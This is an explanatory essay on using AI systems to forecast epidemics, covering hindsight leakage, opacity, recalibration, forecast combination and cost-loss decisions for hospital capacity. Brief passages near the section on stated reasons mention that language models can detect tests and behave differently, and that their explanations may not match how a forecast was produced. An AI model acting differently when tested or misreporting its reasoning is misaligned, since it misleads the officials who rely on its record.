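Revised data can help any forecaster in a retrospective test, but language models have a further advantage because their training text may describe the events they are supposed to predict. A model trained in 2025 has almost certainly processed accounts of the Omicron wave. Telling it to ignore everything after December 2021 does not remove what it learned when researchers ask it to forecast January 2022. This probably explains why the largest models in Douven's study lost most of their advantage on questions resolved after their training data ended.

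This kind of leakage can be partial. In the French study, the largest errors came just before the second lockdown, so the language models evidently did not use knowledge of its date. They could still have learned from later accounts how strictly people followed such rules, which would have improved their estimates of contacts. Checking that the instructions contained only information available at the time does not rule this out.

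Web search can also reveal outcomes to a model being tested on past events. A search limited to pages published before a certain date can return a page that its owner updated later. Even if no page has changed, the search engine may rank pages using information about which ones later proved important. If many early reports about an obscure outbreak are easy to find, the model could infer that the outbreak became serious. Researchers can prevent this by saving the pages on the day of each forecast, but they must start before they know the outcome.

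The people who design a system can also leak information about the outcome into it, even if they limit its training data to the correct dates. Someone building a forecaster in 2025 to predict the epidemic of 2021 knows that variants caused the main waves and will probably include data on variants. A team working in early 2021 would have had to guess which data would matter.

Trying many systems on the same test adds to the problem. In addition to their main result, Aygün and colleagues report 14 strategies that beat the CDC ensemble. The comparison covered only three forecast dates. Although each strategy made 624 forecasts, those from the same date tend to succeed or fail together. The 14 successes are not independent either, since most of the strategies were hybrids of the same few models.

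AI increases the risk of choosing a model that fits past data by chance, because it can try many more models. A human team might try five on last year's data, while a system like ERA can try a thousand. Researchers can reduce this risk by keeping some data out of the search and testing on them only once. Aygün and colleagues did this in their main test by forecasting weeks that came after the ones they used for selection. The test offers less protection if researchers change the system after seeing the result and then test it on the same weeks again.

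Recording forecasts before the outcome is known removes all these advantages of hindsight. This kind of test is slow, however. Testing forecasts for a winter takes the whole winter, and the developer may have replaced the model by the time the forecasts can be scored. Retrospective tests remain useful for finding bad models quickly, because an AI forecaster that fails with every advantage of hindsight is unlikely to do better without it.

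### A new pandemic

No one has yet shown that an AI system can forecast well in real time at the start of a pandemic. Google succeeded in forecasting three familiar diseases, with an established reporting system and, for flu and COVID-19, several years of data. Researchers have tested AI systems on the early COVID-19 pandemic, but they built those systems afterwards.

The RSV result is the closest evidence on how AI would forecast a new virus, because the system had little past admissions data to learn from. But RSV returns every winter, and doctors have studied it for decades. A new virus could spread in summer, affect different age groups or put a different share of patients in hospital. PandemicLLM's performance declined during the BA.5 wave, which was a milder version of this problem because BA.5 was a variant of a virus that had been spreading for more than two years.

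ERA's speed could help, because it can explore in hours or days ideas that would take a human team weeks or months. But it needs outcomes to score its programs against, and the version tested on 2024–25 data used six weeks of them. If infections doubled every four days, they would grow more than a thousandfold in six weeks, and the most important decisions would come before ERA had enough data to choose a program. Simulated outbreaks could replace the missing data only if they resembled the new disease.

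When a disease has too little history, EpiGuard makes no numerical forecast, and a language model instead assigns a warning level based on official reports. This avoids false precision, but it also means the system's reported gains in forecasting accuracy do not apply to a new disease. The warnings would have to be tested separately, by recording them for many small outbreaks and counting how often the outbreaks rated serious grew.

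Government action would also make a new pandemic harder to forecast. The French system made its largest errors when a lockdown began, and a new pandemic could bring several major policy changes within weeks. Google's real-time test took place in an ordinary winter, with no comparable restrictions to predict.

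## Does it matter that nobody can see how an AI forecast was made?

Officials need forecasts most when circumstances are unusual, but if nobody can see how a model works, it is hard to tell whether its track record still applies. Some philosophers think a good record can justify relying on the model anyway, while others want evidence about the model itself.

The problem is older than today's AI. Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to anyone who does not know every part of it that matters for justifying the result. Opacity therefore depends on the person. For example, code can be opaque to people who cannot program but not to programmers. A process is *essentially* opaque if no human could know all those parts. Humphreys thinks this is true of most scientific computing, because the computer carries out too many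 steps too quickly for anyone to follow.

By this standard, many human-built pandemic models were opaque too. Nobody could have checked every simulated infection in Imperial College's model by hand. But its modellers chose the rules and could state them, whereas nobody writes the rules inside a trained neural network. Humphreys asks how humans can evaluate methods that exceed their own abilities. He leaves the question open and does not conclude that people should distrust computers.

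### The case for relying on a record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone understood how it worked, and how lithium stabilises mood is still uncertain. Evidence that the drugs helped patients justified their use. Explanations, however, have misled doctors. Surgeons long treated breast cancer by removing as much tissue as possible because their theory of the disease implied that this would prevent recurrence, until clinical trials showed that the theory was wrong. Policymakers should be similarly cautious about a forecaster who has a persuasive explanation but no track record.

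*Grounds for trust* (Durán and Formanek, 2018) gives the philosophical version of this argument, called computational reliabilism. Even if nobody can follow every step of a simulation, people are justified in believing its results if it is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In an example borrowed from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, a good cup of espresso from a reliable machine makes it likely that the next cup will be good, whereas an unreliable machine makes a good cup only by luck.

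Durán and Formanek do not think that a good score is enough, however. They list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable:

- **Verification and validation:** programmers check that the software calculates what it is supposed to, and researchers compare its results with observations.
- **Robustness:** researchers check whether differently built models agree. Two simulations of a flu-like epidemic in Italy, for example, agreed closely on when it would peak.
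- **History:** the techniques used to build the model have their own successes and failures.
- **Expert knowledge:** specialists judge the assumptions and results, though this is weak evidence by itself.

A forecast hub's scores are a form of validation. Verification and evidence of robustness can be harder to get for AI. A programmer can verify the code that trains a neural network, but there is usually no separate specification of what the finished network should compute. Agreement between AI models is also weak evidence of robustness if they share data and make the same errors.

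The main difficulty with reliabilism is that a reliable process is likely to stay reliable only in similar situations. Aspirin is the same substance every year, but a forecaster's record comes from a few waves, and the virus, the population's immunity and people's behaviour all change from one wave to the next. To judge whether the next wave is similar enough, an official needs some idea of what the forecaster depends on.

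Peters (2024), in *Living with Uncertainty*, argues that requiring full transparency before trusting AI may be too demanding, because science done entirely by humans is uncertain too. That is a good reason not to reject every opaque forecast, but some kinds of insight into how a forecast was made may still be worth demanding.

### The case for wanting more

The philosopher Henk de Regt imagined an oracle that predicts everything perfectly and argued that scientists would still want to know how it worked. In *Descriptive understanding and prediction in COVID-19 modelling*, Findl and Suárez (2021) use the early IHME model to argue that prediction can bring a kind of understanding even without an explanation. A health official would have less reason than a scientist to care how the oracle worked, since it would always be right about whether a new ward was needed. But real forecasts can be wrong,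 and an official needs to understand how a forecast was made mainly to anticipate its errors.

Sullivan, in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models*, argues that a model's hidden workings are not the main obstacle to learning from it. The bigger problem is what she calls link uncertainty, a lack of scientific evidence connecting the model to the thing it describes. She compares three neural networks that are equally opaque:

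| What the network does | Evidence for the link |
|---|---|
| Identifies skin cancer from photographs | Strong, because doctors already know that a mole's appearance is related to cancer |
| Predicts diseases from medical records | Mixed, because the network may partly track doctors' decisions to order tests |
| Guesses sexual orientation from dating-site photographs | Very weak, because many of the features it uses are grooming habits and photo conventions |

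A neural network that guessed sexual orientation from photographs could tell a gay man from a straight man 91% of the time when given five photographs of each, but that score didn't show that the network depended on habits that could change. Google Flu Trends had a similar weakness, because the link between searches and illness was unreliable. Deaths, in contrast, follow cases for reasons that doctors understand. If two opaque models have equally good records, an official should therefore trust one that forecasts deaths from case counts more than one that forecasts them from web searches.

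Sullivan writes about understanding a phenomenon, which is more than an official needs from a forecast. Some critics reply that explaining a phenomenon also requires understanding the model, and *Uncertainties about Link Uncertainty* (Jensen, 2026) describes the continuing debate. Sullivan's argument matters for forecasting because an untested link between a model and the phenomenon may fail without warning.

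*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) argues that developers should build models that people can understand in the first place. Rudin says that simple models are often about as accurate as complex ones when the data consist of meaningful quantities, though many people assume otherwise. Her main example is COMPAS, a proprietary program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 inputs, but three rules based on age and past crimes are equally accurate.

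Rudin also found that understanding a model can make it more accurate. When she worked to predict failures in New York City's power grid, the algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed set of data. The team improved its predictions much more by interpreting the results, which exposed mistakes in the data and false assumptions about how the data arose.

The epidemic record partly supports Rudin. No type of model was consistently best over ten seasons of flu forecasts, and Google's leading system writes readable Python. Officials have therefore not yet had to choose between the most accurate model and one that experts can read. But a readable model can still fail badly, as IHME's simple early bell curve did.

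### A forecaster that nobody could explain

LNQ-ens1, the most accurate forecaster of COVID-19 cases in the US hub, is a good test of both positions. It combined three machine-learning models, and its team set the weights by hand each week based on how the models had performed the week before. Lopez and colleagues found that it beat all the other forecasters, including the hub's ensemble, on most measures. It also beat the baseline in every phase of the epidemic, and its 95% intervals contained close to 95% of outcomes in each phase. The team stopped submitting forecasts in June 2021, before the Delta wave.

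The evaluators could not explain the ensemble's success. Several other ensembles did worse, so combining models was probably not the whole reason. The advantage could have come from one of the three models, the data, the hand-chosen weights or something else, and the team's public description was too brief to show which.

Some of LNQ-ens1's advantage may have come from stopping early. It missed the difficult Delta and Omicron waves, and average coverage is not adjusted for missing weeks. But it must have covered nearly all of the first winter wave, because it made forecasts for about two-thirds of the 73 weeks in the evaluation, or roughly 49, and only about 48 weeks passed between the start of the evaluation and the end of June 2021.

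If the team had continued forecasting, an official who relied only on past scores in early July 2021 would have given LNQ-ens1 more weight than any other model. This would have been reasonable, because the model had already forecast one large wave well. But whether its record still applied depended on why it had succeeded. If it succeeded because of a data source that tracked infections well in 2020, vaccination might have changed how that source related to cases. If it succeeded because of the hand-chosen weights, its record partly reflected the judgment of the person who chose them.

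This is an example of what philosophers call the generality problem for reliabilism. Before anyone can call a process reliable, they have to decide what counts as the same process. If a different person had started choosing the weights, LNQ-ens1 might have become less accurate even though its name stayed the same.

Lopez and colleagues suggest ablation, which means removing one part of a system at a time and rerunning it on past data. This could have shown where LNQ-ens1's advantage came from without anyone tracing the calculations inside the three models. If the advantage had disappeared when the team replaced the hand-chosen weights with equal ones, officials would have known to ask who was choosing the weights. An agency can reasonably require such a test from any supplier whose forecasts it uses.

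Transparency has limits too. Anyone could look up how the hub's ensemble worked, but doing so did not reveal that the one model it ignored would be right about the Delta wave.

### AI weather models

Frequent checking can partly make up for opacity. Since 2025 the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF) has run its own AI model alongside its physics-based one. Nobody can trace exactly why a neural network predicts that a storm will move north, but meteorologists can compare its forecast with the physics-based one before acting, and check it against observations within days. Flu forecasters have fewer chances to check their forecasts because there is usually only one main wave each winter.

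The checks also show which parts of a forecast to trust. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compares AI models' tropical cyclone forecasts with those of ECMWF's physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of 41 storms in 2025, an AI model called FGN gave a higher probability to the places where the storm went than the ensemble did. But FGN and another AI model, GenCast, tended to underestimate peak winds in the earlier part of their forecasts, while the ensemble's average error stayed below 10%. An agency could therefore give the AI models more weight when deciding where to evacuate and less when deciding how strong a storm to prepare for.

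Daily checks provide little evidence about the rarest events, however. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI model could forecast storms stronger than any in its training data. They trained versions of a model called FourCastNet on weather from 1979 to 2015, leaving out different storms, and tested them on the 20 Category 5 cyclones of 2018 to 2023. (Category 5 is the strongest.)

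| What the researchers left out of the training data | Forecasts of Category 5 storms |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Fairly good, though too weak |
| A random quarter of the data, but no strong storms | About as good |
| All Category 3 to 5 storms | Much too weak |
| Category 3 to 5 storms in one ocean region | Some skill in that region |

The random-removal control showed that the failure came from the missing storms, not from having less data. In a typical case, Hurricane Lee in 2023, the version trained without strong storms forecast that the hurricane would weaken at first and then slowly recover to about Category 3, but Lee became a Category 5 storm.

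All the versions were similarly good at forecasting global weather, so ordinary scores would not have revealed the problem. Nothing in the forecasts of Lee indicated that they were wrong, either. Even a simple check on the range of the training data could have missed the problem. The researchers had removed tropical storms with a central pressure below 988 hectopascals (the lower the pressure, the stronger the storm), but the data still contained many storms outside the tropics with pressures that low. Those storms form by a different mechanism and did not help the model forecast tropical ones.

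The last row of the table is more encouraging, because it suggests that the model could learn from similar storms elsewhere. If the same is true of epidemics, training on data from one disease may help an AI forecast another that spreads similarly. A new virus could still be unlike anything in a model's training data, even if weekly hospital admissions are no higher than in past flu seasons.

Sun and colleagues tested only one AI model and one kind of extreme weather, and there is some contrary evidence. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) describes StormGen, a system that produced rainstorms more extreme than any its developers had left in its training data. But StormGen generates realistic storms, which is easier than forecasting which real storm will become extreme. Officials should not assume that an AI forecaster can do this until someone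 has tested it by withholding the worst events from its training data.

### What insight adds to a record

The main benefit of seeing how a forecast was made is a warning that the model's track record may no longer apply. In the cyclone experiment, getting that warning required knowing which storms were in the training data and enough meteorology to judge which of them were similar, but nobody had to read the neural network. A health department can ask which outbreaks an AI forecaster learned from and have an epidemiologist compare them with the current one. Knowing a model's form can also help, as it would have with IHME's bell curve, which could never show a long plateau.

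A second forecast can reveal a possible problem with the first, even if nobody can see how either was made. If an AI forecast suddenly differs from an ensemble of human-built models, the department has a reason to investigate before acting. This is one argument for continuing to fund human modelling teams after AI forecasts become more accurate than theirs. But comparing forecasts is less reassuring for epidemics than for weather, because epidemic models have no equivalent of the laws of physics to rely on when conditions are new.

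Officials also need to know what a forecast already takes into account. Rudin points out that COMPAS leaves out the seriousness of the current crime, so judges have to allow for it themselves, and many may not know that they need to. Similarly, a health official who knows that schools will close next week needs to know whether the forecast already assumes the closure. If it does, lowering the forecast would count the closure twice.

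Seeing how a forecast was made can also reveal value judgements. Suppose a developer trains an AI to forecast a single number of beds, and penalises it three times as much for each patient without a bed as for each empty bed. Adding a bed to the forecast then reduces the penalty by 3 points if demand is higher than the forecast and increases it by 1 point otherwise. The forecast with the lowest expected penalty is the number of beds that demand has only a 25% chance of exceeding. An official who mistakes this for a central estimate and adds a safety margin will allow for the same risk twice. The developer's judgement may be sensible, but the department should know about it and be able to change it.

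In *Inductive risk, understanding, and opaque machine learning models*, Sullivan argues that a model needs more external validation and more transparency when its errors would be more harmful. By that standard, a department could accept an opaque forecast for ordering masks but ask for much more of both before using one to postpone surgeries.

The people affected by a decision also need grounds to challenge it. If 1% of the entries on COMPAS forms contain independent typing errors, about 73% of forms with 130 entries will have at least one. A defendant who cannot see the calculation cannot tell whether the error mattered. The same can happen with public health information. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) reports that during the 2018 California wildfires, Google replaced the official air quality index with an outside company's proprietary model. Residents who doubted its ratings could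 not check how the model had produced them.

A hospital that loses nurses to another city because of an epidemic forecast should be able to check whether the forecaster used the right admissions figures for both places. It should also be able to see the forecaster's main assumptions and its past errors for hospitals of similar size. The hospital can make a serious objection without understanding every calculation.

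### Readable code and stated reasons

AI-written code can show much of how a forecast was made. An epidemiologist can see which data a program uses and whether it assumes that immunity fades, then change that assumption and rerun the forecast. But a readable program can still train a large, opaque model in a single line. The code also doesn't fully show how the AI chose it. Google's AI searches for programs and keeps those that score well, so a department that wants to know which errors counted most needs the scoring rule as well as the program.

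A language model's stated reasons are weaker evidence of how it made a forecast. Rudin gives the example of the news organisation ProPublica, which built a simple model of COMPAS's scores for risk of reoffending. The model used race, and ProPublica concluded that COMPAS depended on race. But age and criminal history are correlated with race, so COMPAS could have produced the same pattern without using race directly. A language model's account of its own forecast can likewise match the forecast while describing a different calculation from the one that produced it.

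Officials can test whether a reason given for a forecast affected it by changing the input. If a language model gives a 35% chance of overflow and cites the coming school holidays, the department can ask several more times with the holidays removed from the prompt. If the average answer stays at 35%, the holidays probably had little effect on the forecast, unless another detail, such as the date, implied them.

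The reasons given with an AI forecast are still useful because people can check the facts in them. If one reason is that hospital admissions are rising in a city where they are falling, an official has good grounds to question the forecast, whether or not that mistake affected it.

Language models can sometimes detect a test and behave differently, so their record in tests may not carry over to real decisions. An agency can reduce this risk by scoring the forecasts it actually uses instead of running a separate test.

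## How much weight should an AI forecast get in a decision?

An AI forecast deserves as much weight as its record in similar conditions supports, but whether that weight matters depends on the decision. A department that would open a surge ward at any risk above 20% will open it whether the forecast is 40% or 70%, but it will act differently at 10% than at 30%. Officials should therefore decide what probability would make them act before they ask how far to trust the AI.

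### The cost-loss rule

Suppose a precaution costs C and prevents a loss of L if a bad event happens. Richardson explains in *Evaluation of ensemble forecasts* that people gain most from a probability forecast if they act whenever the probability exceeds C/L.

If opening the ward costs $2 million and prevents a $10 million loss when the hospitals would otherwise overflow, the threshold is a 20% chance of overflow. At a 10% chance, keeping the ward shut has an expected cost of $1 million, less than the cost of opening it. At 30%, the expected cost is $3 million, so opening is cheaper. L includes only the loss that the ward can prevent. If an overflow would cost $14 million without the ward and $4 million with it, L is $10 million.

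Now suppose admissions are growing and an AI forecaster gives a 10% chance of overflow, but in past growth phases the hospitals overflowed after 30% of its "10%" forecasts. If that record is long enough to rely on, the department should treat the chance as 30% and open the ward, even though a 10% chance would not justify opening it.

Other calibration errors don't change the decision. In the earlier example, hospitals overflowed in 10 weeks out of 100. One forecaster gave 60% in 15 weeks and 1% in the rest, and another gave 95% in the same 15 weeks. The table shows what each forecaster would cost a department with a 20% threshold.

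| Forecaster | Weeks the ward opens | Overflows without the ward | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 10% | 0 | 10 | $100 million |
| 60% or 1% | 15 | 1 | $40 million |
| 95% or 1% | 15 | 1 | $40 million |
| Always 90% | 100 | 0 | $200 million |
| Perfect foresight | 10 | 0 | $20 million |

The 95% forecasts were badly overconfident, but they led to the same decisions as the 60% forecasts. Richardson measures a forecast's value as the share of the possible saving it achieves, with savings measured against knowing only how often the event happens. Here both forecasters save $60 million of a possible $80 million, or 75%. Averaged over users whose thresholds are spread evenly between 0 and 100%, this value equals the improvement in the Brier score over always forecasting the long-run frequency. A good Brier score therefore shows that a forecast is useful across many kinds of user, but a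 department with one particular threshold may gain much more or less.

The rule assumes that the department has to decide now. Suppose it could wait a week, by which time opening would cost $3 million and the forecast would have moved from 30% to either 50% or 2%. If 30% is the right figure today, the forecast has about a 58% chance of rising to 50%. Waiting therefore has an expected cost of about $1.8 million, slightly less than opening now. But a department that needs three weeks to find nurses usually can't wait.

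C and L are also harder to estimate than the example suggests. *Assessing the real-world economic value of weather forecasts under compounding extremes* adds penalties for losses that build on one another and for the trust that users lose after repeated false alarms. The calculated value of a forecast is highly sensitive to these assumptions. If a needless opening makes nurses less willing to volunteer next time, its real cost is more than $2 million and the threshold should be higher.

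### Correcting a forecaster's probabilities

Recalibration uses a forecaster's past errors to correct its new forecasts. For yes-or-no events, a common method works with the logarithm of the odds, logit(p) = ln(p ÷ (1 − p)). If p is the stated probability and p′ the corrected one, then:

logit(p′) = a + b × logit(p)

The number a moves every forecast up or down, which corrects for risks that are consistently stated too low or too high. The number b corrects forecasts that are too extreme or too close to 50%. A value below 1 pulls them towards 50%, and a value above 1 pushes them away. Setting a to 0 and b to 1 leaves the forecasts unchanged. Statisticians estimate both numbers from past forecasts and their outcomes.

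In the ward example, setting b to 1 and a to 1.35 turns a forecast of 10% into 30%, 2% into 7%, and 40% into 72%. It also turns 6% into roughly 20%, so during growth phases the department should open the ward whenever the AI's forecast is above about 6%.

Language models often need a b above 1. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025), which describes a forecasting system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, reports that language models hedge, for example by giving 60% when 85% would be right. But the size of the correction has to come from the forecaster's own record. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) applied a b of about 1.73, borrowed from another study, and its Brier score got 1.7% worse. That b would turn a forecast of 30% into 19%, so a department with a 20% threshold for opening the ward would keep it shut.

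One correction may not suit every situation. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) adjusts *a* separately for each source of questions, because its model's errors differed between sources. A penalty on large adjustments keeps a source with few questions from getting an extreme one. A health department could fit a separate value of *a* for weeks when admissions are rising.

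Recalibration changes the probabilities but keeps them in the same order as long as b is positive. *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?* (2026) applied the formula to AI judgements of scientific evidence. Recalibration cut the Brier scores of four models without special training by 0.077 to 0.102, but hardly changed how well they ranked likely outcomes above unlikely ones.

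In *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts of epidemics*, Rumack, Tibshirani and Rosenfeld (2021) corrected whole distributions instead of single probabilities. They worked with 27 flu forecasters over nine US seasons and did not need to know how any forecaster worked. For each past forecast, they noted the percentile at which the outcome fell. Suppose a new forecast puts 200 admissions at its 70th percentile, which implies a 30% chance of exceeding 200. If 45% of comparable past outcomes fell above their forecasts' 70th percentile, the corrected chance is 45%.

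Deciding which past outcomes are comparable is difficult. Some flu forecasters changed their predictions too little from week to week, so the predictions were too low before the peak and too high after it. These errors can cancel out over a whole season, making the forecaster look unbiased. Rumack and colleagues therefore corrected each forecast using only forecasts made within three weeks of the same date in other seasons. For flu activity one to four weeks ahead, this improved the accuracy of almost every forecaster and left all but two nearly perfectly calibrated.

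A department should expect a smaller improvement in practice. The researchers corrected each season's forecasts using all the other seasons, including later ones that were not yet available. Matching by date also works only if waves arrive at about the same time each year, which COVID-19 waves did not. Matching by growth rate may be better for a new disease, but there would be few past waves to match.

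### How long a record is needed

Suppose an AI forecaster has issued twenty 95% prediction intervals, and three of the outcomes fell outside them. A calibrated forecaster would average one miss. But if the 20 results are independent, a calibrated forecaster still has about a 7.5% chance of three or more misses, so the record is only weak evidence of overconfidence. A good record of that length is also weak evidence of good calibration, because a forecaster whose intervals contain only 80% of outcomes has a 21% chance of two or fewer misses.

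The same problem affects the "10%" forecasts that came true 30% of the time. If there were three overflows in ten forecasts, a calibrated forecaster would see at least that many 7% of the time. With six in 20, the chance falls to about 1%.

A department with a short record can correct the forecast part of the way. Tiwari, Bandaru and Ji (2026), in *When Do Language Models Add Value?*, combine language models' forecasts with existing ones and use separate settings for each source of questions. If a source has n past questions, its own results get a weight of n ÷ (n + 50), and the results from all sources get the rest. Suppose the AI's "10%" forecasts are accurate over all weeks together but come true 30% of the time in growth phases. Applying the same weights gives these corrected probabilities:

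| Past "10%" forecasts in growth phases | Weight on the growth-phase record | Corrected probability |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 17% | 13% |
| 50 | 50% | 20% |
| 200 | 80% | 26% |

With only ten past cases, the ward would stay shut. But the 50 in the formula is a judgement about how surprising a difference between groups would be. Forecasts are usually too low while an epidemic is growing, so a department would have good reason to use a smaller number. If it used 10 instead of 50, the same ten past cases would bring the corrected probability to the 20% threshold.

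These figures assume independent results, but epidemic forecasts are far from independent. If the errors of n forecasts have an average correlation of r, they measure the forecaster's average error about as precisely as n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent forecasts. A supplier might advertise 4,000 forecasts, covering 50 states and four horizons over 20 weeks in two waves. If their errors have an average correlation of only 0.1, they are equivalent to about ten independent forecasts. A department should therefore check how many waves a record covers before considering the number of forecasts.

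### What the weight should depend on

The most useful record consists of forecasts of the quantity the department cares about, made by the version of the AI now on offer and filed by the supplier before the outcomes were known. Flu, COVID-19 and RSV patients compete for the same beds, so accurate forecasts of flu admissions may not show how well an AI predicts overflow. *Beyond Single-Pathogen Forecasts* (2026) recommends linking forecasts of the total burden to thresholds for beds and staff. Ezra Karger, who leads the ForecastBench project, similarly urged researchers to start with the questions policymakers care about, at the panel that Harvard Kennedy School reported.

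The record should also cover the same horizon and epidemic phase as the forecast. If it contains no growth phase, the department could treat the AI's growth-phase intervals as no more reliable than those of past epidemic models, which were often much too narrow.

For a health department, the important comparison is between an AI forecast and the forecast it would otherwise use, which is usually the hub's ensemble. Beating a simple baseline matters little if better forecasts are available. *ForecastBench-Sim* (2026) asked language models to forecast simulated epidemics. In simulations without vaccination, 19 of 24 models beat a simple baseline built from past changes, but only seven beat a standard epidemic model that tracks susceptible, infected and recovered people. The standard model is probably harder to beat in a simulation than in a real epidemic, where behaviour and reporting also change.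 Still, most of the language models would have added little for an agency that already had it.

An AI that makes the same errors as the department's other sources also deserves less weight, even if its own record is good. Human forecasters may be less likely to share those errors. In *Beyond Traditional Surveillance* (2025), public health officials forecast two seasonal quantities, and their forecasts were competitive with those of a traditional computational model. A local epidemiologist's estimate might therefore be more useful than a second AI's, particularly if both AIs learned from the same hospital data.

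### Following the AI or combining it with other forecasts

An AI can be less accurate than the existing forecast and still improve it. Let g be the existing probability and f the AI's. Tiwari and colleagues study the combination:

combined probability = g + λ(f − g)

λ ranges from 0, where the department ignores the AI, to 1, where it follows only the AI. The best value depends on whether outcomes tend to differ from the existing forecast in the same direction as the AI does. For example, if overflow happened 10 points more often than the hub's ensemble predicted whenever the AI was 20 points above the ensemble, λ should be 0.5. If the ensemble now gives 12% and the AI gives 30% after recalibration, the combined probability is 21% and the ward should open. With a λ of one third, it would be 18% and the ward should stay shut.

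Tiwari and colleagues tested this idea on 4,974 questions that already had forecasts from prediction markets, groups of human forecasters or statistical models. After calibration, the best of four language models had a Brier score 25% worse than the existing forecasts. Yet combining the language models with those forecasts improved the score by 3.35%. The models contributed most where few people had taken part in the market or group. Their combined weight fell from about 0.20 in the quarter of questions with the least participation to 0.03 in the quarter with the most.

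The gain is small and not yet well established, because the researchers ran the language models on past questions and a later test on 1,173 separate questions was inconclusive. However, Alur and colleagues found a similar pattern with a stronger system. On questions from active prediction markets, their AI had a Brier score of 0.126 and the market prices 0.111, but a combination that gave the AI about a third of the weight did better than either, at 0.106. On an easier set of market questions, the AI alone did better than the combination, at 0.075 compared with 0.079. Following the AI alone is reasonable only in cases like this, where a long record shows that the other forecasts add nothing.

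When Tiwari and colleagues showed the language models the existing forecast before the models made their own, the benefit of combining the two fell by about half, presumably because the models moved towards the number they had seen. A department should therefore collect forecasts from the AI, the hub and its own staff before anyone compares them.

If its track record justifies more influence, the department can combine the AI's forecast with the finished ensemble. Sending the forecast to the hub would have little effect, because one model barely moves a median of dozens. The department should set the AI's weight before the season and limit how far recent success can raise it, since weights based on a few good weeks failed badly during the Delta wave.

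Combining two calibrated forecasts can also produce an uncalibrated one. Suppose overflow normally has a 10% chance, and two forecasters with no evidence in common each raise it to 30%. Their average is 30%, but each forecaster's evidence multiplies the odds by about 3.9, so the combined evidence implies a probability of about 62%. If both relied on the same evidence, 30% would be right. The department can learn which case is closer by recalibrating the combined forecast. Rumack and colleagues found that combining the flu models and then recalibrating the result worked better than recalibrating each model first.

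### Scoring forecasts by the decisions they lead to

The forecaster with the best general accuracy score may not be the best one for a state to use when it has too few ventilators and must decide which hospitals get them. *Evaluating infectious disease forecasts with allocation scoring rules* (Gerding, Reich and colleagues, 2023) proposes scoring each forecast by the shortages that would result from relying on it.

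The method first finds the allocation that would minimise the expected shortage if the forecast were right. This allocation makes the probability of running out the same everywhere. If one city had a 40% chance of needing another ventilator and a second had a 10% chance, moving a ventilator from the second to the first would reduce the expected shortage. Once the outcome is known, evaluators count the patients who went without a ventilator and subtract the number who would have gone without one even under perfect foresight.

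In a scaled-up version of one of their examples, two cities share 1,000 ventilators, and the forecast leads officials to send them 200 and 800. The cities turn out to need 100 and 1,000, so 200 patients go without. Even perfect foresight would have left 100 without, because 1,100 patients needed ventilators. The allocation score is the difference, 100, and lower scores are better. In this example, a forecast that doubled both cities' expected needs would lead to the same allocation and so get the same score. The allocation score rewards predicting where need will be greatest, while the weighted interval score (WIS) also penalises errors in the total.

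Gerding and colleagues applied the method to two-week-ahead forecasts of US hospital admissions during the first Omicron wave. They imagined that the states shared 15,000 units of a resource and that each newly admitted patient needed one. The table gives averages over 13 weeks for some of the methods they compared.

| Method | Avoidable shortage | WIS |
|---|---|---|
| Hub ensemble | 389 | 70 |
| Split by population, with no forecast | 464 | – |
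| Trained hub ensemble | 483 | 87 |
| CU-select | 502 | 81 |
| JHUAPL-SLPHospEns | 526 | 67 |
| No-change baseline | 594 | 93 |

The forecaster with the best WIS came fourth on allocation. Of the forecasters in the study, only the hub's ensemble did better than dividing the resource by population. But all the results come from one wave, and the ranking could easily change in another. The teams also had not designed their forecasts for this task. The allocation score does not account for fairness, such as whether a small rural hospital should keep a minimum supply.

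The choice of forecaster mattered most when total need was close to supply. When there was plenty for everyone or far too little, even a poor forecast caused little avoidable shortage. A department could use this to decide when an AI forecast is worth paying for.

Evaluators could apply this approach to other decisions, such as whether to open a surge ward. They would add up the losses from needless openings and missed overflows, as in the earlier table. Makkuni and Joshi warn that a model that overreacts can make officials adjust resources repeatedly. A score based on decisions would expose this problem if it included the losses from reversing a decision.

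### Acting when the probability is in doubt

Forecasters' past scores are more useful for choosing a combination of forecasts in advance than for switching to the latest winner. Following whichever forecaster has the best score does stop officials from choosing the forecast that suits them. But the best forecaster on one measure can be mediocre on another, and the leader in one wave may fail in the next.

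Another approach is to choose a policy that works tolerably well across many possible futures. Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed a version of this called robust decision making, which tests each policy in a wide range of simulated futures to find when it fails. The economist Charles Manski warns against "incredible certitude", his term for policy analysis that makes exact predictions from assumptions too weak to support them. He recommends reporting the range of predictions that credible assumptions allow.

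Suppose the department believes only that the chance of overflow is between 5% and 50%. Besides opening the ward or keeping it shut, it could spend $0.9 million to put staff on standby. An overflow would then cause a loss of $4 million instead of $10 million. The table shows the expected cost of each choice.

| Chance of overflow | Keep shut | Standby | Open |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | $0.5 million | $1.1 million | $2 million |
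| 30% | $3 million | $2.1 million | $2 million |
| 50% | $5 million | $2.9 million | $2 million |

Standby is the safer choice when the AI has a short record. If the department trusted a forecast of 30%, opening the ward would be slightly cheaper than standby. But anywhere in the range, standby costs at most $0.9 million more than the best choice, while opening the ward can cost $1.5 million more and keeping it shut $3 million more.

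This method still depends on a judgement about probability, because somebody has to choose the range. If the department allowed for anything between 0 and 100%, opening the ward would have the smallest worst-case regret, $2 million compared with $2.9 million for standby. As a forecaster accumulates reliable results, the department can justify a narrower range, and the robust choice approaches the one the cost-loss rule would give.

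Kayyem, the former homeland security official, wants a person to remain responsible for the decision. *Pandemic Resilience* (O'Sullivan, Hupert and colleagues, 2023), a report for the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, reaches the same conclusion. That person can still give an AI forecast a great deal of weight. The AI can estimate the chance that a hospital will overflow, but someone has to decide how much harm a postponed operation does compared with a patient left in a corridor, and that judgement determines how high the chance must be before operations are postponed.

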